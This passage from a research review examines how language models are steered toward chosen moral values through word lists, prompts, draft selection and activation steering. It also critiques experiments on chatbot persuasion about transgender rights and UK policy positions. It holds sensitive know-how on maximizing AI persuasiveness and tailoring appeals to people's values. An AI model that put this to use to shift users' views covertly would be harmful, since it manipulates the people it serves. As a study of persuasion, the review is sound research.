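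More recent systems combine the two methods. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes a retriever that first filters claims by their estimated political position and removes those whose estimates vary too much. It then ranks the rest by similarity to the debate topic or the opponent's opening statement, and passes the top five to a language model. The model uses them to build a political persona for the debate and is instructed not to copy their wording. Since the retrieved claims no longer have to serve as finished sentences, even an awkward or outdated one can help show what someone with those politics might argue.

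## Directing a language model toward chosen values

A language model can write an argument about nuclear energy that appeals to the value of authority, even if no newspaper has printed one. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those probabilities to pick the next one. To make the text appeal to a chosen moral foundation, a designer can adjust the probabilities directly, change the instructions, train the model further, alter its internal calculations, or choose among finished drafts.

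### Raising the probability of chosen words

Before the Moral Debater, Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, adjusted the probabilities directly. They described a person's beliefs by his or her stances on up to 48 "big issues", such as abortion and the death penalty, which users of a debating website had declared on their profiles. Alshomary later presented these stances and the moral foundations as two alternative ways to model an audience. The 2021 system worked in four steps:

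1. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on about 400,000 arguments so that it would write like a debater.
2. For each side of each big issue, they listed up to 25 words that were much more typical of arguments for that side than of arguments in general.
3. For each person, they merged the lists that matched the person's stances.
4. As GPT-2 wrote about a new topic, an algorithm adjusted its internal record of the text so far to make the listed words more probable, while keeping the text fluent.

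In one example, the topic is whaling and the user supports environmental protection and opposes torture. GPT-2 produces the word "sport" before the adjustment and "cruel" after it.

To test the method, the researchers trained simple classifiers to guess a person's stance on each big issue from the claims generated for that person. Accuracy averaged 54% with the adjustment and 50% without it. It was only 52% with claims people had written themselves, so what someone says about one topic reveals little about their stance on another. Human judges did somewhat better in a test that avoided known problems with the word lists, inferring the stance correctly in 45% of cases and wrongly in 26%.

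A word list also controls only the vocabulary of a claim, not its reasoning, so making the word "obedience" more probable could produce an attack on obedience as easily as an appeal to it.

### Naming the value in the instructions

Newer models follow instructions, so a user can ask for an argument for school uniforms whose only moral appeal is to fairness. The instruction changes the probability of every later token, so the user does not have to list fairness-related words. The prompt can name the moral foundations to use, or it can include a reader's questionnaire scores and let the model choose.

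Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, measured how much difference such an instruction makes. They used Schwartz's ten values and everyday conversations, not moral foundations and arguments. An open model with 13 billion parameters wrote the next turn of 1,000 dialogues. The baseline command was "Generate a short response," and the other asked for a short response that "aligns with the value" and named one of the ten. They chose a model without moral guardrails because guardrails might have interfered with the instruction.

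A second model, the value detector, checked for the requested value in the last two turns of the original dialogue, and then in the last turn together with the new response. Each dialogue had one of four outcomes:

- Gain: the value was absent before and present after.
- Retention: it was present both times.
- Loss: it was present before and absent after.
- Neutral: it was absent both times.

The score for a value is

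*S* = gains + retentions − losses − 0.5 × neutrals

A neutral outcome lowers *S* less than a loss does because some values do not fit some conversations. The researchers then rescaled *S* so that 0 was the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. For self-direction, the baseline command produced 175 gains, 192 retentions, 118 losses and 515 neutrals, so *S* was −8.5. The possible range was −655 to 1,000, so the rescaled score was 0.39. The command that named self-direction raised it to 0.85.

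The average score over the ten values rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The detector found the value in 55% of cases with the baseline command and in 82% when the command named it. Conformity, probably the closest of the ten to the authority foundation, improved least, from 41% to 51%.

These figures probably overstate how much a prompt controls an argument. The detector has an F1 of only 0.66 on its own test data, and a response might satisfy it just by mentioning the value. The score also has no penalty for unrequested values. A response that expressed self-direction, as requested, and five other values would count as a full success, but the Moral Debater's rule would reject it.

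### Keeping the best of several drafts

Abbo and Belpaeme suggest using their score to choose between prompts. A system can similarly choose between drafts by generating several arguments from the same prompt, scoring each with a moral tagger and keeping the one that scores highest. This applies the reranking method from the previous section to newly generated text.

If a share *p* of drafts appeal to the requested foundation, the chance that at least one of *n* drafts does is

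1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at an authority argument for uniforms appeal to authority. The chance of getting at least one such draft is 83% with five drafts and 97% with ten, but the tagger still has to identify it. Suppose the tagger recognises 80% of the drafts that appeal to authority and wrongly labels 20% of the others as authority. If the system keeps the first draft labelled as authority, or any draft if none has that label, it succeeds 58% of the time with five drafts. Generating more drafts cannot raise this above 63%, because only 63% of the drafts labelled as authority appeal to it.

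A tagger that gives scores instead of labels can be better for choosing among drafts, if its highest scores go to the clearest appeals. But picking the highest-scoring of many drafts also favours text that the tagger scores too highly, such as a paragraph full of words like "respect" and "duty" that makes no real case from authority. A different tagger or human readers should therefore evaluate the result.

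The method also depends on the model producing some suitable drafts. If 5% of drafts appeal to authority, a set of five has only a 23% chance of including at least one, even if the tagger makes no mistakes.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, adjusting its weights to make similar text more probable. For this task, each example would pair a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations with an argument that fits all three.

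People have labelled few arguments by moral foundation, so suitable training examples are scarce. A tagger could label many more, but the model would then learn the tagger's mistakes. For example, a model trained on the Moral Debater's authority labels might learn to write about laws and officials without giving any reason to respect them. Paying people to write or check a few thousand arguments would avoid this.

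Abbo and Belpaeme object that fine-tuning fixes values in the model's weights, even though values differ from one conversation to the next. This is a good objection to training a model on one moral profile, but it applies less to a model trained on requests that specify many different sets of moral foundations, because the user can still choose the set each time.

### Adding a direction to the activations

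A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Researchers can change the activations while the model runs, without changing its weights or prompt.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each foundation, they gave the model about 200 short scenarios and averaged its activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, which involved other foundations or mere social conventions. The difference, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction *v* that represents the foundation in that layer. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activations *h*:

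*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

A positive *α* strengthens the foundation and a negative one suppresses it. The researchers measured the effect by having each model rate the items of a newer version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's rating changed almost linearly with *α*.

Strong steering can damage a model's other abilities. In the 11 models the researchers checked, changing the activations by up to a fifth of their usual size lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points. Changes twice as large lowered scores by up to 5.2 points.

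Steering worked better for some foundations than for others. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the same *α* moved the authority rating less than a fifth as far as the care rating, and the loyalty rating about a third as far. Yu and colleagues got a larger effect on both with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. They combined the ten features closest to each foundation's direction and steered with those. This was more effective in 17 of the 20 combinations they tried, but it lowered the Llama model's general knowledge score by about 3.4 points.

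These results cover only the model's ratings of moral statements, so they don't show whether its arguments would change too. A model that gives a higher rating to the statement that children should learn respect for authority may still generate an argument for school uniforms based on bullying rather than authority. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders cannot use it on a model that a company offers only through an interface.

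The directions also overlap, which makes steering harder. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority were hard to tell apart, so steering toward loyalty may well produce appeals to authority too. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14. The models therefore did not reproduce the division into individualizing and binding foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for the same division by another method and found no sign of it. The study used three smaller models without instruction training. For each of six foundations, including liberty, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. Each probe's weights form a direction, and the cosine between two directions measures their similarity: it is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.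 The moral directions had an average cosine of about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic, so the foundations are distinct in these models but partly related.

If the individualizing and binding groups existed inside the models, directions within each group would be more alike than directions from different groups. The test for this had little statistical power. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the *p*-value could not fall below 0.10 even if the predicted grouping fitted best. In the smallest model, the *p*-value ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the layers, so at least three other groupings fitted better at every layer. This is some evidence against a strong division, but the test could easily have missed a weak one.

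The two studies reached different results on purity. Reblitz-Richardson found that care and purity were the most consistent pair, while Yu and colleagues found purity far from the other foundations in most of their models. The studies used different models, texts and ways of calculating directions, any of which could explain the difference. For now, a designer who wants binding arguments has good reason to steer toward loyalty, authority and purity separately and check each result, instead of assuming that one "binding" direction exists.

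### What a chatbot was told to do and what it did

With any of these methods, the requested framing *F*, the set of foundations the text is supposed to appeal to, can differ from the realized framing *μ*(*a*), the set it does appeal to. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) provide unusually good data on this difference in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, because they kept full transcripts of conversations between a chatbot and people whose values they had measured.

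The chatbot used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and argued for transgender rights. In November 2024 the researchers assigned 1,430 US adults to talk to it and 1,447 to a control group that had no conversation. Everyone first answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The survey software inserted each person's answers into the chatbot's standing instructions as a "user profile", according to an earlier draft of the study, *Can AI Reduce Prejudice at Scale?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2024). The instructions told GPT-4o to identify the values most central to that person and argue in terms of them.

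They also set out a series of steps, based on a style of doorstep campaigning called deep canvassing:

1. Make contact and ask where the person stands.
2. Draw out the person's values.
3. Affirm those values.
4. Build understanding through shared values or simulated personal stories.
5. Reframe the case for transgender rights to suit the questionnaire profile.
6. Repeat the main points and suggest an action, such as contacting a representative.

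GPT-4o was instructed to avoid arguing, look for common ground, keep its messages short and write at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. Each conversation lasted about six exchanges.

GPT-4o served as both *V* and *G* in the notation used earlier, so a mismatch could arise when it chose the foundations or when it wrote the arguments. The profile did affect the text in one published conversation, where GPT-4o told a participant that compassion for those who are suffering was "a crucial virtue you hold", closely following the wording of a questionnaire item.

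Crabtree and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score how much the chatbot actually emphasised each moral foundation in 1,315 conversations. Fairness scored highest in about nine in ten, although participants' own priorities varied much more. The chatbot's two most emphasised foundations matched the participant's top two in 36% of conversations. Only one matched in 48%, and neither did in 16%.

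This is better than chance, since two foundations picked at random would match both of a person's top two 10% of the time, one 60% of the time and neither 30% of the time. But care and fairness are common priorities, so a chatbot that always used those two, regardless of the questionnaire answers, would also beat chance, perhaps by a similar margin. The overlap figures alone therefore do not show how much of the matching came from personalization.

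### The matching score

The researchers also calculated a matching score from 0 to 100. It was the average of the participant's questionnaire scores for the five foundations, weighted by the chatbot's emphasis on each.

Take an invented parent and an invented conversation about uniforms:

| Foundation | Parent's score | Chatbot's weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.240 |
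| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Authority | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Purity | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.725 |

The matching score is 72.5, although authority, the parent's top value, gets only a tenth of the emphasis. The real scores centred on about 69, and half fell between roughly 60 and 80. These scores are hard to interpret because they also depend on how generously people answer the questionnaire. Someone who scores 0.9 on every foundation gets a matching score of 90 whatever the chatbot says.

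### How far the chatbot adapted

Crabtree and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much the chatbot's emphasis on each moral foundation changed with a participant's questionnaire score for that foundation, holding the other four scores constant. The relationship was positive and significant for all five foundations, so the chatbot did adapt. But the coefficients were much larger for care (0.24) and fairness (0.26) than for loyalty (0.06), authority (0.08) and purity (0.07).

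The published coefficients can be used to predict the chatbot's emphasis for different people. The first row of the next table represents someone who scores 0.5 on every foundation, and each other row raises one of those scores to the maximum of 1.

| Participant | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on everything | 29% | 48% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| Authority raised to 1 | 28% | 46% | 1% | 12% | 12% |
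| Loyalty raised to 1 | 26% | 52% | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Purity raised to 1 | 31% | 44% | 3% | 8% | 14% |

Arguments written for a person who ranks authority far above every other value would still emphasize fairness nearly four times as much as authority. For someone who ranks loyalty first, the emphasis on fairness rises slightly more than the emphasis on loyalty, although the fairness increase could be due to chance.

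### Why it leaned toward fairness

The topic is probably part of the reason. Transgender rights are usually a matter of equal treatment, and the chatbot's opening question was about "rights and privileges". Many participants would have brought up equality themselves, as one did by replying that "everyone should be treated equal". GPT-4o was instructed to affirm the values people expressed, so in such a conversation one instruction favoured fairness while another favoured the values in the questionnaire profile.

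The model's training may also contribute. Crabtree and colleagues suggest that safety training favours the language of harm and fairness. Yu and colleagues found that training after the initial stage changes how models represent the foundations, but not in a consistent direction. It made Llama and Mistral models easier to steer and Qwen models harder. They did not study GPT-4o, so we can't conclude much about it from their results. The model in Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment had no moral guardrails, yet when given the plain command, it expressed universalism, which includes concern for everyone's welfare, more often than any of the other nine values. This is only weak evidence that the lean does not require safety training, because universalism was also the most common value in the dialogues the model was continuing.

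A third possibility is that the measurement produces part of the lean. Gemini may label any mention of rights as fairness, even in a sentence that appeals mainly to family loyalty. The researchers repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and got nearly the same results, which rules out a bias specific to Gemini but not one that both models share. People would need to label a sample of the conversations to settle this.

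The order and phrasing of the examples in the instructions may also have anchored the chatbot, as Crabtree and colleagues mention. The topic seems the most likely of these explanations to account for much of the lean toward fairness, because it would affect the chatbot, the participants and the annotator. A simple test would be to give the same chatbot a topic where authority is an obvious concern, such as school discipline. If fairness still dominated, the model or the annotator would be the more likely cause.

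Crabtree and colleagues propose testing chatbots on invented questionnaire profiles before an experiment, monitoring which moral foundations they use, giving them examples of good and bad tailoring, and fine-tuning them lightly on a balanced set of labelled text. Alternatively, ordinary software can pick the highest-scoring foundation, and the prompt can request only that one. A tagger can then check each reply and trigger a new draft if the foundation is missing. GPT-4o is old by late-2026 standards, and a current model may follow the same instructions more closely.

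### Generation compared with retrieval

Generated text is more fluent than an argument assembled from newspaper sentences, and it can include moral premises that a newspaper leaves unstated. A language model can also reply to what a reader has just said, as GPT-4o did with each participant.

Generation offers more control in principle because it does not depend on what people have already written. In practice, both systems had a default mix of values that was hard to change. The Moral Debater leaned toward the binding foundations whether or not anyone requested them. GPT-4o leaned away from them by default, and a strong preference for authority barely changed this. In both cases, only an audit of the output revealed the problem. The comparison is rough because the systems covered different topics and used different measures of moral content.

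Retrieved arguments are easier to trace, since every sentence the Moral Debater takes from its archive comes from an article that someone can look up. In Crabtree and colleagues' example of a loyalty appeal, the chatbot describes a mother who grew closer to her transgender son by supporting him, but gives no source for the story. In their example of an authority appeal, it cites research from "respected institutions like Harvard and Johns Hopkins" without naming a study. The authority appeal is also doubtful as moral framing, since a reader who cares nothing for obedience or tradition may still trust medical researchers.

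A system can combine the two methods by retrieving the factual premise and generating the moral one. In an argument for school uniforms that appeals to care, the system would retrieve the claim that uniforms reduce bullying from the archive, along with its source. The model would write only the sentence about a school's duty to protect its pupils, which expresses a value and needs no source.

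## Experiments on the persuasiveness of generated moral arguments

A parent who supports school uniforms more after reading a generated argument about fairness may have responded to the fairness, or just to hearing any case for uniforms. Which of these an experiment can detect depends on its comparison group. Studies of generated moral arguments often merge three questions:

1. Does a generated moral argument persuade better than no argument?
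2. Does it persuade better than a generic argument for the same topic and side?
3. Does an argument that matches its reader's values persuade better than one that appeals to other values?

Suppose, with invented figures, that parents' support for school uniforms on a scale from 0 to 100 averages 40 if they read nothing, 45 after a mismatched moral argument, 47 after a generic one and 48 after a matched one. Support after the matched argument is 8 points higher than after reading nothing, 3 points higher than after the mismatched argument and 1 point higher than after the generic one. Only the 1-point difference shows what tailoring adds, because a generic argument requires no knowledge of the reader.

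### Six readers of the Moral Debater

Alshomary and colleagues addressed the second question by comparing the Moral Debater's morally framed arguments with its uncontrolled ones. They addressed the third only indirectly, using political ideology as a proxy for values. They gave experienced writers and editors in the United States a political quiz from the Pew Research Center, then chose three people it classed as solid liberals and three it classed as core conservatives. All six read all 60 arguments and, for each side of ten topics, ranked the individualizing, binding and uncontrolled versions by how effective they found them.

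The best rank is 1, and three equally effective versions would each average 2:

| Readers | Individualizing | Binding | Uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three liberals | 1.80 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| Three conservatives | 1.63 | 2.23 | 2.13 |
| All six | 1.72 | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The individualizing arguments ranked 0.36 places higher on average than the uncontrolled ones (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.57). Alshomary and colleagues conclude that a focus on morals can make arguments more effective, but the data support a narrower claim, because the binding arguments were also morally framed and ranked last. The two morally framed versions had an average rank of 1.96, against 2.08 for the uncontrolled one, so moral framing in general made little difference.

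The researchers also report that conservatives ranked a framed argument first 75% of the time and liberals 63%. They interpret this as a sign that conservatives were more susceptible to moral arguments. But both figures are close to the 67% expected if readers had chosen at random, since two of the three versions were framed.

On the third question, the liberals preferred arguments that appealed to care and fairness, the values that moral foundations theory associates with them. The conservatives preferred these individualizing arguments too, by a wider margin. This fits the survey evidence that most conservatives name care as their top value, which would mean the individualizing arguments matched both groups. But the binding arguments were a poor test of binding values, since they appealed to those values no more than the uncontrolled arguments did. They were also of slightly lower quality,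 which alone could explain why they ranked last.

Alshomary and colleagues suggest that framing helps most when an argument challenges the reader's own view. Among liberals, individualizing arguments ranked an average of 0.40 places better than uncontrolled ones in these cases, and 0.23 places better overall. Among conservatives, the lead was 0.64 in these cases and 0.50 overall, if topics on which the reader was undecided count as challenging. The researchers add that binding arguments became slightly more effective than uncontrolled ones for conservatives whose views they challenged, but the mean ranks were 2.19 and 2.22, a difference equivalent to one place in one of about 36 rankings.

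### Why 120 rankings are not 120 readers

The significance tests treat the study's 120 rankings as if they were independent, but each reader supplied 20 of them. Someone who likes arguments about harm will tend to rank them first on topic after topic, so the later rankings add less information than the first. A standard formula gives the number of independent rankings that would be equally informative:

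effective number = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of rankings, *m* is the number per reader, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between one reader's preferences on different topics. If *ρ* is 0.1, the 120 rankings are equivalent to about 41 independent ones, and the interval for the 0.36 advantage widens to 0.02 to 0.70. If *ρ* is 0.2, they are equivalent to 25, and the interval includes zero. Both values are illustrative, but neither is high for a matter of taste.

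The formula accounts for only one of the overlaps. All six people read the same 20 individualizing texts, so one unusually good text could win six times.

A cruder check is to count each reader once. If all six preferred the individualizing arguments on average, the chance of them all agreeing by coincidence, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. For the three conservatives alone it would be 25%, so three people are too few for this test to establish what conservatives in general prefer.

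The agreement scores are similarly hard to interpret. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.51 among the conservatives, 0.35 among the liberals and 0.29 among all six. Alshomary and colleagues take the higher scores within each group to mean that people with similar politics agree more. But *W* also tends to be higher in smaller groups. Random rankings would average 0.33 in a group of three and 0.17 in a group of six, so the liberals agreed barely more than they would by chance.

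The study also measured readers' opinions of the arguments, not changes in their views. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that ratings of how effective a message seems may overestimate how well it persuades. The six readers' explanations suggest that moral framing was not their main concern. When asked whether knowledge or views affected their rankings more, they chose knowledge in nine of twelve answers. In nine of twelve answers, they also preferred arguments containing knowledge new to them.

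Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and call the results preliminary. The study showed that the system could produce arguments good enough to test, but it did not settle the second and third questions.

### A chatbot against no conversation

Crabtree and colleagues answered the first question with a much larger sample, randomly assigning 2,877 US adults either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated their warmth toward transgender people on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, their support for transgender rights, and their willingness to act, for example by signing a petition.

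Warmth rose by 3.9 to 5.2 points, depending on how the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The next table gives their most heavily adjusted estimates, with 95% confidence intervals. The last two rows are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Right after the conversation | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth (points) | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Support for rights | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
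| Willingness to act | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

The immediate gains are fairly secure. The main threat is that 12.2% of the people assigned to the chatbot left before the final questions, against 1.5% of the control group. If the chatbot drove away people who disliked its message, it would look more persuasive than it was. Weighting the remaining participants to correct for this changed the results little. In a worst-case calculation, which assumes that the extra control participants had the most extreme answers possible, the effect on warmth could be as low as −2.0 points, but the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero.

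After a week, no effect was robust. Only 1,155 people answered the second survey, so its estimates are imprecise, and the results differ across the three outcomes. Most of the gain in willingness to act disappeared. The estimated effect on support did not fall, but its interval now includes zero. The experiment can't show whether the effect on support faded or too few people remained to measure it.

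The control group had no conversation, so the trial does not show whether tuning the arguments to people's moral values made them more persuasive. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot making an ordinary case for transgender rights might have done just as well.

Among people who talked to the chatbot, a closer match between the conversation and their values correlated with a larger increase in warmth. Each 10 points on the matching score was associated with 2.0 more points of warmth (standard error 0.8). Full overlap between the participant's top two moral foundations and the chatbot's was associated with 4.8 more points than no overlap (standard error 1.9). Neither measure predicted any additional change a week later.

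The researchers did not randomize the matching, so other explanations remain. Because the chatbot leaned toward fairness, it matched best with people who already cared about fairness, and they may have been easier to persuade on this topic with any argument. The researchers controlled for participants' care and fairness scores, politics, initial warmth and engagement, which weakens this explanation but does not rule it out.

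People's changing attitudes may also have affected what the chatbot said. GPT-4o was instructed to affirm the values that people expressed, so someone who was already becoming warmer might have started to talk about equal treatment, which would have led the chatbot to talk about it more. The size of the correlation is another reason to doubt that the relationship is causal. The middle half of conversations scored between about 60 and 80, and if the relationship were causal, moving across that range would add 4 points of warmth, as much as the whole conversation added on average.

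Support for transgender rights rose less among people who scored higher on loyalty, authority or purity, who are the people tailoring is supposed to reach. This may be because the chatbot neglected those values or because these people opposed the position more strongly, and the trial had no arm that could separate the two explanations.

### Moral reframing against seven other prompts

The best evidence on the second question comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100, talked with a language model, and rated the position again. In most cases, the model argued for the position. The experiments covered 707 positions and 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. The control groups talked about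 something else, such as dogs or office work.

The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each persuasive conversation. The basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, so its conversations correspond to generic arguments. The other seven prompts each added a strategy. The next table compares these seven with the basic prompt across all the experiments, and gives the average number of checkable factual claims the models made per conversation in the last experiment.

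| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from basic prompt (pp) | Claims per conversation, last experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information: lead with new facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture: choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate: combine strong arguments as an advocate would | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms: show that others agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling: tell personal stories | −0.02 | 6.9 |
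| Moral reframing: appeal to the person's values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listen first, then persuade | −1.53 | 2.4 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 4.3 |

The deficit for moral reframing is small but unlikely to be chance (*p* < .001), since the standard errors are all about 0.23 pp. The basic prompt moved people 8.34 pp further than the control conversation did, and the information prompt moved them 10.60 pp further. Moral reframing fell 0.78 pp short of the basic prompt, so it moved people about 7.6 pp further than the control. In these experiments, a generated moral argument was clearly more persuasive than no argument, but slightly less persuasive than a generic one.

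The deficit also varied between experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues give separate estimates for the two conversations in their first experiment and for each of the later experiments:

| Conversations | Moral reframing against basic prompt (pp) | Claims, moral reframing | Claims, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, first conversation | −0.53 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| First experiment, second conversation | −0.25 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
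| Second experiment | −0.77 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Third experiment | −1.82 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

All four estimates are negative, but only the last is statistically significant on its own. The third experiment used only commercial models, including the strongest in the study. These models included more facts when told simply to persuade, while moral reframing kept the number low. If that is why the gap grew, moral reframing could be a bigger disadvantage with current models, which are stronger still, but one experiment is too little to establish a trend.

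### What the moral reframing prompt tested

The prompt instructed the model to start by exploring the values behind the person's worldview, look for keywords that indicate moral foundations, and present the position as a way of upholding those values. Because the prompt included no questionnaire scores, the model had to infer the reader's highest values, *V*(*r*) in the earlier notation, during the conversation and then build an argument on that guess.

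A model that spends its first turns asking about values has fewer left for arguing. The conversations averaged seven turns, and participants could leave after two. Deep canvassing, which also starts with questions, was the least persuasive strategy. A system that already had a reader's questionnaire scores could skip these questions, so the result may understate how persuasive moral framing can be with good information about the reader.

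The researchers tested personalization separately by giving some models information about the person they were talking to. In the first experiment, this was the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later experiments, they also trained models on personal data such as age, party and ideology. Personalization added 0.43 pp on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and every version added less than 1 pp.

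This is a precise estimate of a small benefit, but it concerns personal information in general. People's written reasons often reveal their values, as Reddit posts do, but nobody measured those values or told the model to match them. The average also combines all the prompts, so it does not show whether personal information made moral reframing more effective. The study did not test the third question, whether a matched appeal beats a mismatched one.

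### Facts and other sources of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of the difference between prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion. Moral reframing produced about 1.1 fewer claims per conversation than the basic prompt, weighting the four sets of conversations as in the overall estimate. At 0.30 pp each, the missing claims would account for roughly 0.34 of the 0.78 pp deficit. The rest would need another explanation, such as the turns spent asking questions.

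This calculation is rough because the researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence also changes a model's tone and structure. Facts seem to help, but what they are about matters too. In the last experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less, possibly because claims about how many others agree are less convincing than other evidence.

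Other choices affected persuasion more than moral reframing or personalization did. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 percentage points. Conversation was also more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 points for GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast this result with a smaller study by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Format matters when comparing experiments because moral framing has different opportunities to persuade in an essay from the Moral Debater than in a conversation with GPT-4o.

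The researchers also trained a model to predict which replies would persuade, generated at least 12 candidates at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. This raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points for open models and 0.6 points for commercial ones. A designer with enough data could therefore select drafts by their predicted effect on readers instead of using moral match as a proxy. Combining the most effective settings produced an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

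A month after talking with GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original change. In Crabtree and colleagues' study, the estimated effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7 after one week, which is 43% of its initial size. The effects may therefore have persisted to a similar degree in both studies, with only the larger study big enough to distinguish them from zero.

### Chatbots promoting greener behaviour

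*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) tested a moral foundations strategy in a trial on climate change and plastic use. About 1,200 American adults either read a fixed text or talked with a standard or personalized chatbot. Within each format, the message used one of four strategies: picturing one's future self, moral foundations, concrete actions, or whatever the model chose. The last is closest to a generic argument.

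The participants' attitudes and intentions barely changed. With about 300 people per strategy, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference between two strategies only if it was about 0.23 standard deviations or more, though adjusting for people's starting points may have improved the precision. Crabtree and colleagues' largest effect was about that size, and it came from comparing a conversation with no conversation. The trial could therefore easily have missed a realistic advantage for moral framing over another strategy. It also couldn't show whether the messages worked better than no message, because everyone received a persuasive message.

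The study's most useful result for designers came from showing the same messages to language models, some playing the human participants and others playing invented people. Both kinds of simulated reader changed their attitudes significantly. Testing moral arguments this way would be much cheaper than recruiting people, but a designer who relied on it could conclude that an argument works when real readers would ignore it.

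### What could reconcile the results

The results appear to conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Crabtree and colleagues found that a morally tailored chatbot was more persuasive than no conversation. The moral reframing prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also outperformed its control, and by more points, though on a different scale and on other topics. It did worse only against a generic argument, which Crabtree and colleagues did not test.

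Poor writing is a less likely explanation for the negative result. Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared language models with human persuaders, and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. The models were old, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and results varied widely between studies. Few of the comparisons involved personalization, so models could still be worse than people at tailoring arguments. But the pooled result shows no general weakness in machine-written persuasion that would explain why moral reframing did well in some psychologists' experiments and badly here.

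A negative result for a moral prompt is also compatible with a real benefit from matching. Let *q*₁ be the share of conversations in which the moral prompt leads the model to appeal to the reader's top value, and *q*₀ the share in which the generic prompt does so anyway. Let *b* be the benefit of such an appeal and *c* the cost of whatever the moral prompt displaces, such as facts and time. The measured difference is

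(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*b* − *c*

If matching increases persuasion by 2 pp and occurs in 70% of morally prompted conversations and 40% of generic ones, it contributes only 0.6 pp to the difference. If the moral prompt also reduces persuasion by 1.4 pp in other ways, the net deficit is 0.8 pp, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. The deficit would be the same if matching had no effect and the prompt reduced persuasion by 0.8 pp in other ways. Their result shows that the prompt was a poor choice overall, but not which of these cases is true.

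A serious concern is that *q*₁ − *q*₀ may be small. GPT-4o leaned toward fairness even when given a questionnaire profile, so a prompt without one may have changed the values in its arguments even less. Generic prompts can also produce moral appeals, which would reduce the difference further.

The choice of topics may matter too. Moral reframing can help most when people reject a position because its usual defence appeals to values they don't share. Transgender rights may be such a topic. Many of the 707 British positions probably were not, and an average over all of them would hide a benefit limited to a few. To test this explanation, researchers could ask people to rate in advance how familiar and how moral the usual argument for each position is, then check whether reframing helps more where both ratings are high.

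Finally, the studies measure different outcomes, and policy ratings, warmth toward a group and rankings of essays may not respond to the same things. In Crabtree and colleagues' trial, willingness to act rose more than twice as much as support for rights, measured in standard deviations. A moral appeal may do more to make people care about an issue than to change their position on it, and the policy scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used would largely miss that effect.

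### A trial that would separate the questions

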